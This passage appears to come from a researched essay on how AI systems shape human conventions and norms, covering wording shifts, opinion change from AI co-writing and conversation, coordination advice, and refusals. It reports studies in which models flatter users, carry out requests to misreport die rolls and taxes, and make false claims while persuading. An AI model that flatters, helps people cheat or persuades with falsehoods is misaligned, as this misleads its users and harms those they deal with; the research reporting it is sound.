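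The only remaining support for AI-favoured words is taste, and it is slight. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between two research summaries that differed in how many such words they contained, with "delve" and other notorious words removed beforehand. People chose the summary with more of these words 52.4% of the time. The experiment tested whether the people who rate AI answers during training could have taught models to prefer these words. A small bias could do this when repeated over many ratings, but for an individual writer, other considerations can easily outweigh such a small advantage.

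For other kinds of wording, a person who differs from everyone else can lose a lot.

| Wording | What a person loses by differing alone |
|---|---|
| Synonym, such as "delve" for "explore" | Almost nothing |
| Category name in shared records | Other people can't find her entries |
| Form of address | She seems cold or too familiar |
| Definition in shared use | Her figures don't match anyone else's |

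An AI tool translating a delivery contract might define an order as late after 24 hours, though the shop and the depot have always used 48. If both adopt 24, neither can return to 48 alone without arguing over every bill. They will therefore keep the new definition even without the tool, and even if neither cares which number it is.

An AI that drafts a firm's emails in German could move its staff from the formal "Sie" to the informal "du", or the other way. Someone who uses a different form from everyone else seems distant if it is "Sie" and presumptuous if it is "du". Because the penalty falls on whichever form is unusual, it works like a loss from failing to match, though it can look like people enforcing a rule on each other. If people objected to "du" even in an office where most of them used it, they would be sanctioning the word itself.

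The need to match other people's wording can also overcome a dislike of AI wording. In the experiments in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents repeatedly described things to one another. People at first resisted expressions they thought came from an AI. As the agents' expressions moved closer to what the group was already saying, pressure to conform increasingly outweighed that resistance. The stigma that helped drive out "delve" might therefore have much less effect on a category name that everyone needs.

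A minority that always uses the same word can sometimes overturn a name that everyone shares. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a game in which 24 AI agents had settled on a name, and six more stubborn ones among them replaced it after 162 interactions. Results varied widely between models, and in two models no minority of any size tested could replace the name. The agents had no careers or friendships, so the numbers don't carry over to an office. Still, an assistant that always writes the same name resembles a stubborn minority, and it may write a large share of what people read.

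### "Truancy" and "school avoidance"

Suppose the schools in one district have always filed unexplained absences under "truancy", and an AI assistant that drafts attendance records starts to call them "school avoidance". The old name implies that the pupil is at fault, while the new one suggests that the pupil is in distress. After a year, 80% of staff use the new name in the files and in conversation. The alternative to test is going back to "truancy".

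Matching matters in the files because counsellors search for cases by name, and a teacher who files under a different name may wait weeks for help, so k is 2. Staff mildly prefer the new name (v = 0.2), some colleagues would think "truancy" harsh (h = 0.5), and the longer phrase is a slight nuisance (c = 0.4). The assistant's drafts save effort worth 0.5.

In the staffroom, everyone understands both names, so k is zero, and the assistant plays no part. The other values are the same. All the numbers are invented.

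| | D with the AI | D without the AI | D with no sanctions from anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Staffroom | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The term "school avoidance" is therefore self-enforcing in the files and sanction-dependent in conversation. If colleagues stopped minding the word "truancy", a typical teacher would go back to saying it but would still type "school avoidance" into the system.

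The files would then be weak evidence of what teachers believe. Even a teacher who disliked the new name enough to make v −1 would do better by 0.2 to file under it. The kinder word could last for decades while staff went on blaming pupils, and it might itself begin to sound like an accusation. The change of name could still matter to pupils if the old name led to a warning letter and the new one leads to a meeting with a counsellor.

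AI-written records can also make the name look more secure than it is. Suppose the assistant is newer, writes 40% of the files and always uses "school avoidance", while staff use it in only 30% of the files they write themselves. The visible share, meaning how common a pattern looks once AI-written text is counted, is 58%. This is above the tipping share without the assistant, 49%, so anyone who counted all the files would expect the name to survive. But if the assistant disappeared, only 30% of new files would use it, and staff would have reason to return to "truancy".

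No published study appears to have tracked whether people pick up a value-laden term like this from AI text and keep using it. The nearest research, *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024), examined models' own wording, including whether they chose "congressperson" over "congressman" and used "they" for one person. When asked for "correct" or "natural" language, models wrote most like they did when asked to reflect conservative values. They used gender-neutral forms more often when the prompt gave more explicit context about the choice of words. A model that varies like this would push different users towards different terms, which makes it less likely to shift a whole community to a new one.

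Loaded terms in a prompt also affect an AI's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that replacing one contested political term with another moved the answers of all seven openly available models it tested towards the side that uses the new term. Someone who picks up such a term from an AI and uses it in prompts may get more answers that lean the same way, which could affect their opinions.

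Yakura and colleagues' method could in principle track a value-laden term in podcasts, but "delve" was an unusually easy case because it had no connection with the news and one model favoured it strongly from a known date. A term like "school avoidance" can spread because of a new law, a campaign or a change in medical opinion, and a study would have to separate these causes from the influence of AI.

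## Shifts caused by AI recommendations and advice

Advice from an AI can change people's own views, or only their beliefs about what others do or approve of. A system that advises many people at once can also determine who does what, as a navigation app does when it splits cars between two roads. These effects may look the same in a count of behaviour, but they fare differently once the advice stops.

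### Opinions that shift while people write

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short online post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers set the assistant to argue either for or against social media. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

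In a survey later in the same session, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.5 for the writing. The assistants also slightly shifted what participants recalled having thought before writing, so people's memory of their old opinion is a poor baseline.

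Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, reported two more experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and some of them saw AI suggestions that favoured testing. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had a weaker effect.

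The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Its 1,097 participants had given their opinions weeks earlier. Those who wrote with biased suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while those who wrote alone did not. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand and telling others straight afterwards did not reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

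Distrust protects people from AI persuasion in some settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots persuade people less when the chatbots seem politically biased. The experiment used conversations, in which people can see that a chatbot is arguing with them. They may find it harder to discount an argument that autocomplete suggests as the end of a sentence they are writing.

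Both of the 2026 experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing task. The second also measured them weeks before it, which shows that people's opinions had changed but not how long the change lasted. Williams-Ceci mentioned several possible causes, whose effects would probably last for different lengths of time. If people infer their opinion from what they have just written, the change might persist, as the effect of a preselected questionnaire did overnight. If the suggestions only bring one side's arguments to mind, the change should weaken as people forget those arguments.

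People can also take an AI's advice without changing their minds. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. They switched in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Such a switch may only be deference on that question. But the researchers also found that working with a biased AI made people's judgements more biased, and that effect seems more likely to last.

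### How long a changed opinion lasts

Conversations about conspiracy theories provide the best evidence that an AI can change opinions for more than a few hours. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, while it hardly changed among a control group that discussed an unrelated topic.

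The researchers questioned people from the first of their two experiments again after ten days and two months, and detected no rebound. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been almost 13 points on a 100-point scale under the original analysis.

*Science*, which published the study, later warned readers about problems in the data. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the published analysis had used different screening criteria, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and they still report a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. By then the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced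 the paper's results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, so the basic effect looks sound.

Changes in political opinion can also last for weeks. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* ("AI bots have become frighteningly good at political propaganda"), a Bulgarian report of a Bloomberg column, describes a study that tested 19 language models on nearly 80,000 people. Conversations of about ten minutes shifted opinions, and the shift remained a month later. A fixed 200-word statement from an AI was not especially persuasive. When the researchers told the models to overwhelm people with information, one model's accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, so some of the lasting changes may have rested on false claims.

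| How the AI influenced people | Last measurement | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested text about social media | Same session | 45% favourable, against 35% without AI |
| Suggested text about school tests | Soon after writing | Nearly half a point on a five-point scale |
| Political conversation | One month later | Opinions still shifted |
| Conversation against a conspiracy theory | Two months later | Belief still about 20% lower |

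The effects that researchers have followed for weeks all came from open argument. Suggested text may influence people quite differently, so its effects may not be equally durable.

In the conspiracy conversations, the arguments seem to have mattered more than who made them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* goes further, concluding that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI. An opinion that rests on remembered arguments should survive even if people later stop trusting the AI that supplied them. Trust still made some difference, though, because Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted generative AI more.

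A conversation with an AI might also change how people judge claims about events that happen after the conversation ends. Researchers tested a chatbot on 1,514 adults who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the results suggest that one conversation could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events.

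### Why a lasting opinion is not a convention

Suppose a chatbot convinces a woman that the moon landings were real. She would have no reason to return to her old belief even if all her friends still held it, because her opinion rests on what she takes to be the evidence. The AI has changed only her conviction, v in the formula, so the change is not a convention.

If her friends would mock her, she may keep quiet about changing her mind, and an observer who only listened to the group would conclude that the chatbot had no effect. A whole group could privately change its mind and go on repeating the old theory because each member fears how the others would react.

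People pick up opinions from those around them, so even a private opinion depends partly on others. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model that separates this social influence from the influence of an AI assistant. At each step, a person's values move part of the way towards the average of her neighbours' values and part of the way towards her AI assistant's record of her own values. They also move towards whatever suits current conditions, and drift a little at random.

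An opinion that an AI has changed throughout a community should last longer than the same change in one person, because neighbours pull each other's opinions closer together. Suppose a woman starts with the same opinion as her neighbours' average, any gap between them closes by a tenth each month, and nothing else affects her. If an AI shifted only her opinion by 10 points and then had no further influence, about 2.8 points of the shift would remain after a year. If it had also shifted all her neighbours by 10 points, the whole shift would remain. Neither case is a convention, because she would lose nothing by disagreeing with her neighbours. The experiments so far have mostly changed the opinions of people who don't know each other.

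The assistant in this model also causes another kind of shift, which depends on people continuing to use it. It learns its user's values with a delay, so it keeps pulling her towards values she used to hold. If conditions change at a steady rate and everyone moves together, the model's equations imply that people's values trail 1 + α/λ times as far behind as they would without the assistant, where α is the strength of its pull and λ is how quickly it updates its record of their values. If α is twice λ, their values trail three times as far behind. If people stopped using the assistant, the extra lag would gradually disappear, even though nobody had rewarded or punished them for keeping their old values. A survey taken while people were still using it couldn't show which of their opinions depended on it.

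### "Most people here arrive late"

An AI can also start a convention without changing anyone's preferences, by telling people what others do. Suppose 30% of dinner guests in a town arrive twenty minutes late and the rest arrive on time. Guests don't care which they do as long as they arrive with the others. Newcomers ask a chatbot about local manners, and it wrongly tells them that most guests arrive late.

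If matching another guest's arrival is worth 1 and nothing else matters, the net gain from arriving late rather than on time is 2p − 1, where p is the share of guests who arrive late. The true share is 30%, so the gain is −0.4 and a well-informed guest comes on time. A guest who takes "most people" to mean 70% calculates a gain of +0.4 and comes late, because people act on the share they believe is true.

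The outcome depends on how many guests believe the chatbot. Because the tipping share is 50%, the chatbot has to persuade about 29% of the previously punctual guests. If it persuades 40% of them, 58% of all guests arrive late, and even people who never asked the chatbot have reason to do the same. The chatbot's claim is then true, and the new convention lasts without it. If the chatbot persuades only 20%, the late share reaches 44%. The guests who believed it keep finding most guests already at the table, and they go back to coming on time.

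The chatbot has changed what guests expect others to do, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. An opinion survey would miss this change because guests still want to arrive when the others do. An investigator would have to ask guests how many others they expect to be late, and compare their answers with how many actually arrive late.

False claims about what others approve of can last longer, because people may never test them. Suppose a chatbot tells the staff of an office that most people there resent colleagues who take phone calls at their desks. Going into the corridor is a nuisance, but the staff expect the blame for staying to be worse, so they go. In fact their colleagues would hardly mind, and the blame would bother them less than going into the corridor does. But since everyone leaves the room to take calls, nobody finds this out.

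This pattern depends on a sanction that people expect but almost nobody would apply. An investigator who entered the true blame in the deviation test would predict the wrong outcome, because a person who took a call at her desk would gain 0.4. Under the blame that staff expect, she would lose 0.5, so the rule could continue for years after the chatbot has gone. It might then end within a week, once somebody took a call at her desk and nobody reacted. A chatbot's praise for a person's good manners, by contrast, would be a reward, and its effect would end when the praise did.

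An AI that helps people write can give others a false impression of their opinions, even if it makes no claims about them. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the assistant wrote all or part of about 37% of the sentences in its users' posts. Measured in standard deviations, the opinions in the posts shifted more than twice as far as the writers' attitudes. A reader who took the posts as the writers' own views would therefore overestimate how far opinion had shifted. This wouldn't create a convention on a question like whether social media is good for society, because the reader gains nothing by agreeing with the majority. But she might become more reluctant to disagree in public, which would make the apparent majority look even larger.

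### Two couriers, a bridge and a tunnel

Giving everybody the same advice helps people who want to match each other and frustrates people who want to spread out. If a chatbot recommends the same quiet beach to every visitor, the beach will soon be crowded. These visitors need different recommendations, coordinated to spread them across beaches.

In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann described the conditions under which people would follow such instructions. An adviser picks a combination of actions at random, using odds that everyone knows, and tells each person only her own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if nobody would do better by ignoring her part while the others follow theirs. In symbols, for every action a that the adviser might recommend to a person, and every alternative b,

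Σ π(a, s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

Here s is what the adviser tells the others to do, π(a, s) is the probability of the combination of a and s, and u is the value of the result to the person. The sum is over every possible s. The two friends who let a coin choose their restaurant are a simple case.

Suppose two couriers from rival firms set out for the same town at eight every morning. They can take a bridge or a longer tunnel, and they slow each other down if they choose the same one. The table gives invented journey times in minutes, so lower is better. The first number in each cell is the time for the courier choosing the row.

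| | Other takes the bridge | Other takes the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bridge | 40, 40 | 20, 30 |
| Takes the tunnel | 30, 20 | 50, 50 |

Each morning a navigation app randomly sends one of two rival couriers over a bridge and the other through a tunnel. The courier on the bridge takes 20 minutes, but would take 50 if he joined his rival in the tunnel. The courier in the tunnel takes 30 minutes, but would take 40 if he joined his rival on the bridge. Over time each averages 25 minutes. Each saves time by following the app, whichever road he gets, so the arrangement works without fines for ignoring it.

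When the app shuts down, the roads and the couriers' preferences stay the same, but neither courier knows where the other will go. If they choose independently and at random, neither has a reason to change their odds only when each has a three-in-four chance of taking the bridge. They then take the same road on about 62% of mornings, and their average journey grows from 25 minutes to 35.

The old pattern involved no sanctions but still depended on the AI, so the deviation test has to remove the app's signals as well as any sanctions.

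How much the couriers lose without the app depends on whether they can coordinate some other way. If they know each other, they can take turns, with one using the bridge on even dates and the other on odd dates. They might also settle into a habit where one always takes the bridge and the other always takes the tunnel. Neither would gain by switching alone, so the app would have left a convention behind, but one of them would have the slower road every day. If different couriers drove each morning, they couldn't form habits and would need a rule that strangers could follow, such as one based on number plates.

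An adviser can also favour one side while everyone still follows its advice. If the app gave one courier the bridge on nine days out of ten, he would average 21 minutes and his rival 29. The rival might complain to the company that runs the app, but he would still do worse by ignoring it on any given morning, and worse without the app altogether.

### Instructions that have to stay secret

A calendar can replace the couriers' app because it doesn't matter whether each courier knows where the other is going. Some useful instructions, though, work only if people don't know what others have been told.

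Suppose two lorry drivers can take a main road or a narrow lane. If both use the main road, each takes 30 minutes. If only one uses the lane, he takes 20 minutes, but his lorry causes a jam where the lane rejoins the main road, so the other driver takes 60. If both use the lane, they get stuck and take 75 minutes each.

An app chooses among three plans with equal odds: both drivers take the main road, only the first takes the lane, or only the second does. A driver the app sends to the lane knows the other is on the main road, so he expects a trip of 20 minutes if he obeys and 30 if he refuses. A driver it sends to the main road can't tell which route the other is taking, so he expects an average of 45 minutes if he obeys and 47.5 if he tries the lane. Both drivers therefore obey, and their overall average is about 37 minutes.

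The arrangement would break down if the app showed each driver the other's instructions. On days when both were told to use the main road, each would see that the lane was free and could save 10 minutes by taking it. Alternating by the calendar, with one driver in the lane each day, would be stable but would average 40 minutes. With no signals at all, each driver would use the lane at random, on about two days in five, and the average would be 42 minutes.

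This arrangement is further from Lewis's conventions than the couriers' arrangement is. Someone who drives on the right is happy for everyone to know it, but a lorry driver on the main road would rather the other driver didn't know, because the other might then take the lane. The drivers can't restore the pattern by talking openly. If the app closed, they would need a dispatcher they both trusted to keep each driver's instructions from the other.

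## Costly norms that rest on AI approval or refusal

Drivers follow a navigation app because it gets them home sooner. But people usually give something up when they admit a mistake, credit a source, tell a client that an AI helped or pass up a chance to deceive a customer, even if everyone else does the same. Norms like these fail the deviation test unless conviction or sanctions outweigh the loss. An AI that praises candour or refuses to help with a lie can provide part of the incentive to comply, and the norm may then fail when the AI changes.

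The norm of disclosing AI use is a good example, because people who follow it tend to be trusted less. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of perceived legitimacy, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). Concealment is also hard to detect. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often saw disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody could verify it, and several preferred to describe their AI use vaguely. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues, without data, that the pressure to underreport AI use is strongest for the most important work.

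### Obstacles and sanctions

If a chatbot refuses to write fake reviews for a restaurant owner, writing them herself will take an evening. This obstacle is the same whether or not she has doubts about fake reviews, and it disappears if another program will write them.

The chatbot may also tell her that fake reviews are dishonest, but this criticism works as a sanction only if she minds it. Posner and Rasmusen point out that criticism fails as a sanction when the person attributes it to ignorance or malice and expects no harm from other people hearing it. Nobody else hears the chatbot's criticism, and she can easily attribute it to a clumsy filter. People may also care less about how they behave towards a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that Cohn and colleagues found people cheat about three times as much when dealing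 with a machine as with a person.

Whether an AI's refusal blames the user depends on the reason the AI gives. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by whether the model gives no reason, says it is unable to help, cites the company's rules or calls the request wrong. Only the last type clearly blames the user. When they gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models, most of the models refused mainly on ethical grounds. A typical refusal of such a request is therefore both an obstacle and an attempted sanction. Milder requests, such as one for an overgenerous reference, might get a different response.

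Whether the blame works is unknown, because studies of refusals have mostly measured how much people dislike them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that flat refusals got the worst reactions, and that people with malicious aims resented refusals more than people with innocent aims did. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The AI in that study only said that it couldn't answer, so it blamed nobody. A user who resents a refusal may feel ashamed and drop her plan, or she may open another app.

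Older evidence suggests that a machine's blame can affect people. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) cites experiments in which talking robots influenced people's moral norms, and another experiment in which people thought less of robots whose rebukes were too harsh or too mild for the offence.

Approval can support a costly norm or weaken it. An AI that praises someone for admitting a mistake rewards her for following the norm. Reassuring her after a breach weakens the norm by relieving guilt, a sanction she would otherwise impose on herself. The AI may also give her a justification to repeat to critics, such as "you were protecting your own time". A reply can seem to approve even if it contains no praise. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) warns that a machine can unintentionally imply that it is willing to set a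 norm aside.

| What the AI does | How it works | What probably remains once it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds help | Obstacle | Nothing, if another tool will help |
| Expresses disapproval | Sanction, if the person minds | Some guilt, if she came to agree |
| Praises compliance | Sanction, in the form of a reward | Nothing, unless she came to value complying |
| Reassures someone after a breach | Relief from guilt | Her opinion of that incident |
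| Supplies a justification | Relief from guilt, and a defence against blame | An argument she can use again |

### Flattering advice and apologies

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how reassurance affects people who are in a quarrel. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what people had done or planned to do 49% more often than the humans did.

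They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined a quarrel in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that replied in one of these two ways. The table compares people who got endorsing replies with people who got disapproving ones.

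| | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants' letters to the other person showed a similar difference. Half of those who had read endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read disapproving ones. In the second experiment, telling participants that a reply came from a human instead of an AI did not change how much it influenced their judgement or their willingness to make amends.

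These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people less apologetic and how much from criticism making them more so. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took it as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare flattering AI with neutral AI, in an extra experiment with 1,099 people reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. One flattering conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism may have produced much of the gap. If so, a chatbot that became less critical could make people less willing to apologise, even if it never flattered them.

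Cheng and colleagues measured these effects straight after the exchange, so nobody knows how long they last. A person's view of one quarrel could last for months, as other opinions do after a conversation with an AI. But she could keep believing she was right that time and still think people who are wrong should apologise. The norm would weaken only if the reassurance also changed how she judges later quarrels.

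The longest study found little sign of such a change in character. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI had up to twelve conversations with it about personal matters. By the end, people with the flattering AI scored no lower on intellectual humility than those with the neutral one. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

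Turning to an AI for advice could also weaken the norm of apologising in another way, because friends often tell people when they owe someone an apology. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who discussed a problem with a flattering AI were more likely to feel they had talked about it enough. If they then say less to their friends, their friends have fewer chances to express disapproval, however strongly they believe in apologising. People might go back to their friends if the AI disappeared, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not survey participants again after the three weeks ended.

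### Getting a machine to cheat

Cheating through an AI can spare people the guilt of lying themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report ten die rolls for 1 cent per spot. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls, and how | People who were honest |
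|---|---|
| The person | 95% |
| A program, following rules the person wrote for each number | About 75% |
| A program, trained on example data the person chose | About 50% |
| A program, set by a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as she would if she wrote a rule turning every 2 into a 6, so she can more easily avoid seeing herself as dishonest. Her conviction, v in the formula, counts for less while she uses the dial.

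The effect seems to depend on how people report, so honesty should mostly return when they have to report the rolls themselves. This is an inference, because the comparisons were between different groups of people and didn't follow anyone from delegating back to reporting. Generosity carried over between games at Harvard, which suggests that long practice at delegated cheating could also leave a habit.

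In later experiments, Köbis and colleagues tested whether agents would refuse to cheat. They passed written instructions to four language models and to human agents, whom they paid to comply. The agents had to report die rolls or fill in a tax return on which honest reporting sent money to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, whereas the models carried out about 60% to 95%. A boss who replaces an employee with a model may therefore lose someone who would have refused to cheat.

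The researchers also added warnings against dishonesty. In the die experiment, three of the four models still usually complied until a sentence at the end of the request explicitly forbade misreporting. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. But the warnings took effect only after people had asked the models to cheat, so they did nothing more than block the request, which would go through if the warning were removed.

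Blocking a person's request may not teach her much. Participants in Heger and Slonim's study who were forced to donate were not more likely to give later. If honesty works the same way, a business owner whose chatbot blocks her fake reviews won't become more honest, but one who reads an objection and decides for herself not to post them might.

### If people take over the enforcement

A costly norm can continue after an AI stops praising and refusing if people apply the sanctions themselves. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) make a related point about language in *Technohybridism*, arguing that a machine's output has no normative authority of its own and that its wording can become a norm only through what people take up, correct and reuse.

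The clearest sign that people have taken over enforcing a norm is that they correct one another without prompting from an AI. For example, a translator tells a colleague that clients deserve to know which passages a machine translated. Newcomers learn the rule from colleagues, and clients start to ask about it. A colleague who says only "the assistant flagged this" is passing on the AI's sanction, and may stop correcting others when the flags stop.

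People sometimes enforce a different rule from the one the AI supported. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), 491 people in Britain could spend their own money to destroy the bonuses of others who had counted emojis with or without AI help. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus when someone had used AI for every task. They also punished people who said they had used no AI more than people whose records showed they had used none, apparently because they doubted the claim.

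People were willing to pay to punish, but much of the punishment fell on AI use, which gives users a reason to hide it. Heavy users were, however, punished less when they admitted their use than when the experimenters had recorded it. A disclosure norm would last only if people objected to concealment more than to AI use.

Some professions may already be close to that point, because their readers reward openness about AI use without any help from software. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts trusted research summaries more when the summaries disclosed AI involvement, and many favoured disclosure.

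Disclosure could also survive if it stopped drawing a penalty. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) detected no penalty for disclosing AI help among professional code reviewers, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. If the penalty is close to zero, even a mild belief in openness is enough to sustain disclosure. But when everyone assumes that an AI helped, readers learn little from being told, and people may drop disclosure as pointless.

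### If people come to hold the value themselves

A norm can also outlast the AI because people have internalised the value behind it. Posner and Rasmusen think the example of adults and peers may do the most to develop a sense of guilt. An AI might also help by explaining why readers need to know a source, but if it inserts the citation automatically, the writer has little reason to think about it.

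People who hold a value act on it even when they cannot be sanctioned for ignoring it. A student credits a friend for an idea in her essay that only she could know was borrowed, and a translator discloses machine translation to a client who would never have found out. People who hold a value may also apply it to things the AI never mentioned, such as crediting a colleague in a meeting. Saying that honesty matters is weaker evidence of holding the value, because people may say so to please whoever asks.

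The table shows what to expect after the AI falls silent, depending on what supports the norm.

| Situation | Only the AI supported it | People enforce it | People hold the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could break the norm in secret | She breaks it | She probably breaks it | She keeps to it |
| A colleague breaks the norm openly | Nobody objects | Others object | Others may disapprove but say nothing |
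| Most people stop following it | The rest stop too | Enforcement weakens | Committed people continue |

These signs are easier to interpret after the AI has stopped enforcing the norm. Until then, colleagues may rarely see a breach, so their silence doesn't show whether they would object to one. If people do correct each other, they may be acting from conviction, so AI enforcement and personal conviction can both support the norm in the same office.

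No published experiment appears to have accustomed a group to an AI's approval or refusal of a costly act, then withdrawn it and measured what the group did. The closest design is a driving experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023), described in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026). Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles, and the researchers tracked how often they gave way to each other, including after automatic braking and steering were switched off. This tracking revealed effects on reciprocity that immediate performance would not have shown. Giving way requires a driver to give something up, as an apology does, but the machine helped with the driving and did not praise or blame anyone.

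## When conventions become duties and how cases get misclassified

People often blame those who break a convention, even when the convention would hold without blame. A developer who starts a new service in FastAPI while the rest of her team uses Flask makes extra work for her colleagues, and they may call her selfish. Philosophers disagree about whether such a team has a convention, a norm or both. An observer who sees the blame, or sees only the shared behaviour, may misjudge why the pattern persists.

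### Why people blame those who break conventions

Lewis held that every convention is also a "socially enforced norm". In Southwood and Eriksson's (2011) reconstruction of his argument in *Norms and Conventions*, each member of a group with a convention has reason to think that her conforming will suit both her and most of the others, and that they have reason to expect it. The others can work out that she has reason to think this, so if she doesn't conform, they will be surprised and will tend to explain her conduct in a way that discredits her. Their low opinion, reproaches and distrust then enforce the convention.

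Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, reaches a similar conclusion from people's interests. He thinks a rule is likely to acquire moral force if nearly everyone in a community follows it and each follower benefits when the people she deals with follow it too. Conventions tend to meet both conditions. Breaking such a rule harms someone who followed it and expected the same in return, and Sugden argues that people come to resent this.

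These conditions suggest which AI defaults could turn into duties. A developer who uses Flask is better off if her teammates use it, so she has grounds to resent one who doesn't. A freelancer whose accounting program gives clients 30 days to pay is unaffected by other freelancers' terms, so she has no grounds to resent those who set different ones. Inflated reference letters are self-enforcing, but each referee would be glad if the others were more measured, so if one returns to measured praise, only her own candidate might be annoyed.

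Conventions that suit some people better than others may be especially likely to be moralised. Bruner (2018) argues in *Coordination, conflict, and externalization* that people are likely to moralise norms for problems where they want to coordinate but have conflicting interests. If a team adopts Flask because it is an assistant's default, but some members would have preferred FastAPI, those who like Flask stand to gain by calling it the considerate choice.

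### Southwood and Eriksson's reply

Southwood and Eriksson argue that conventions and norms are different in kind, even though they often occur together. They define a norm as a requirement that a significant proportion of a group accepts, and whose acceptance is common knowledge. People who accept a requirement are ready to criticise anyone who breaches it and to regard such criticism as fair. A convention needs only a pattern of behaviour and the expectations and desires that explain it.

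In their main example, some friends have lunch at Imelda's Inn every Friday at noon. This is a convention, which each friend follows because she wants to see the others and expects them to be there. But moralistic parents have left them all loathing social obligations, so if anyone felt bound to come, the friends would stop enjoying the lunches and the convention would end.

Norms can also exist without conventions. Australians could all accept that nobody should go naked on the beach while each of them secretly wanted to. A norm can also persist when hardly anyone follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid sharing what they caught. If they had no longer felt obliged to share, they would have had no reason to avoid company.

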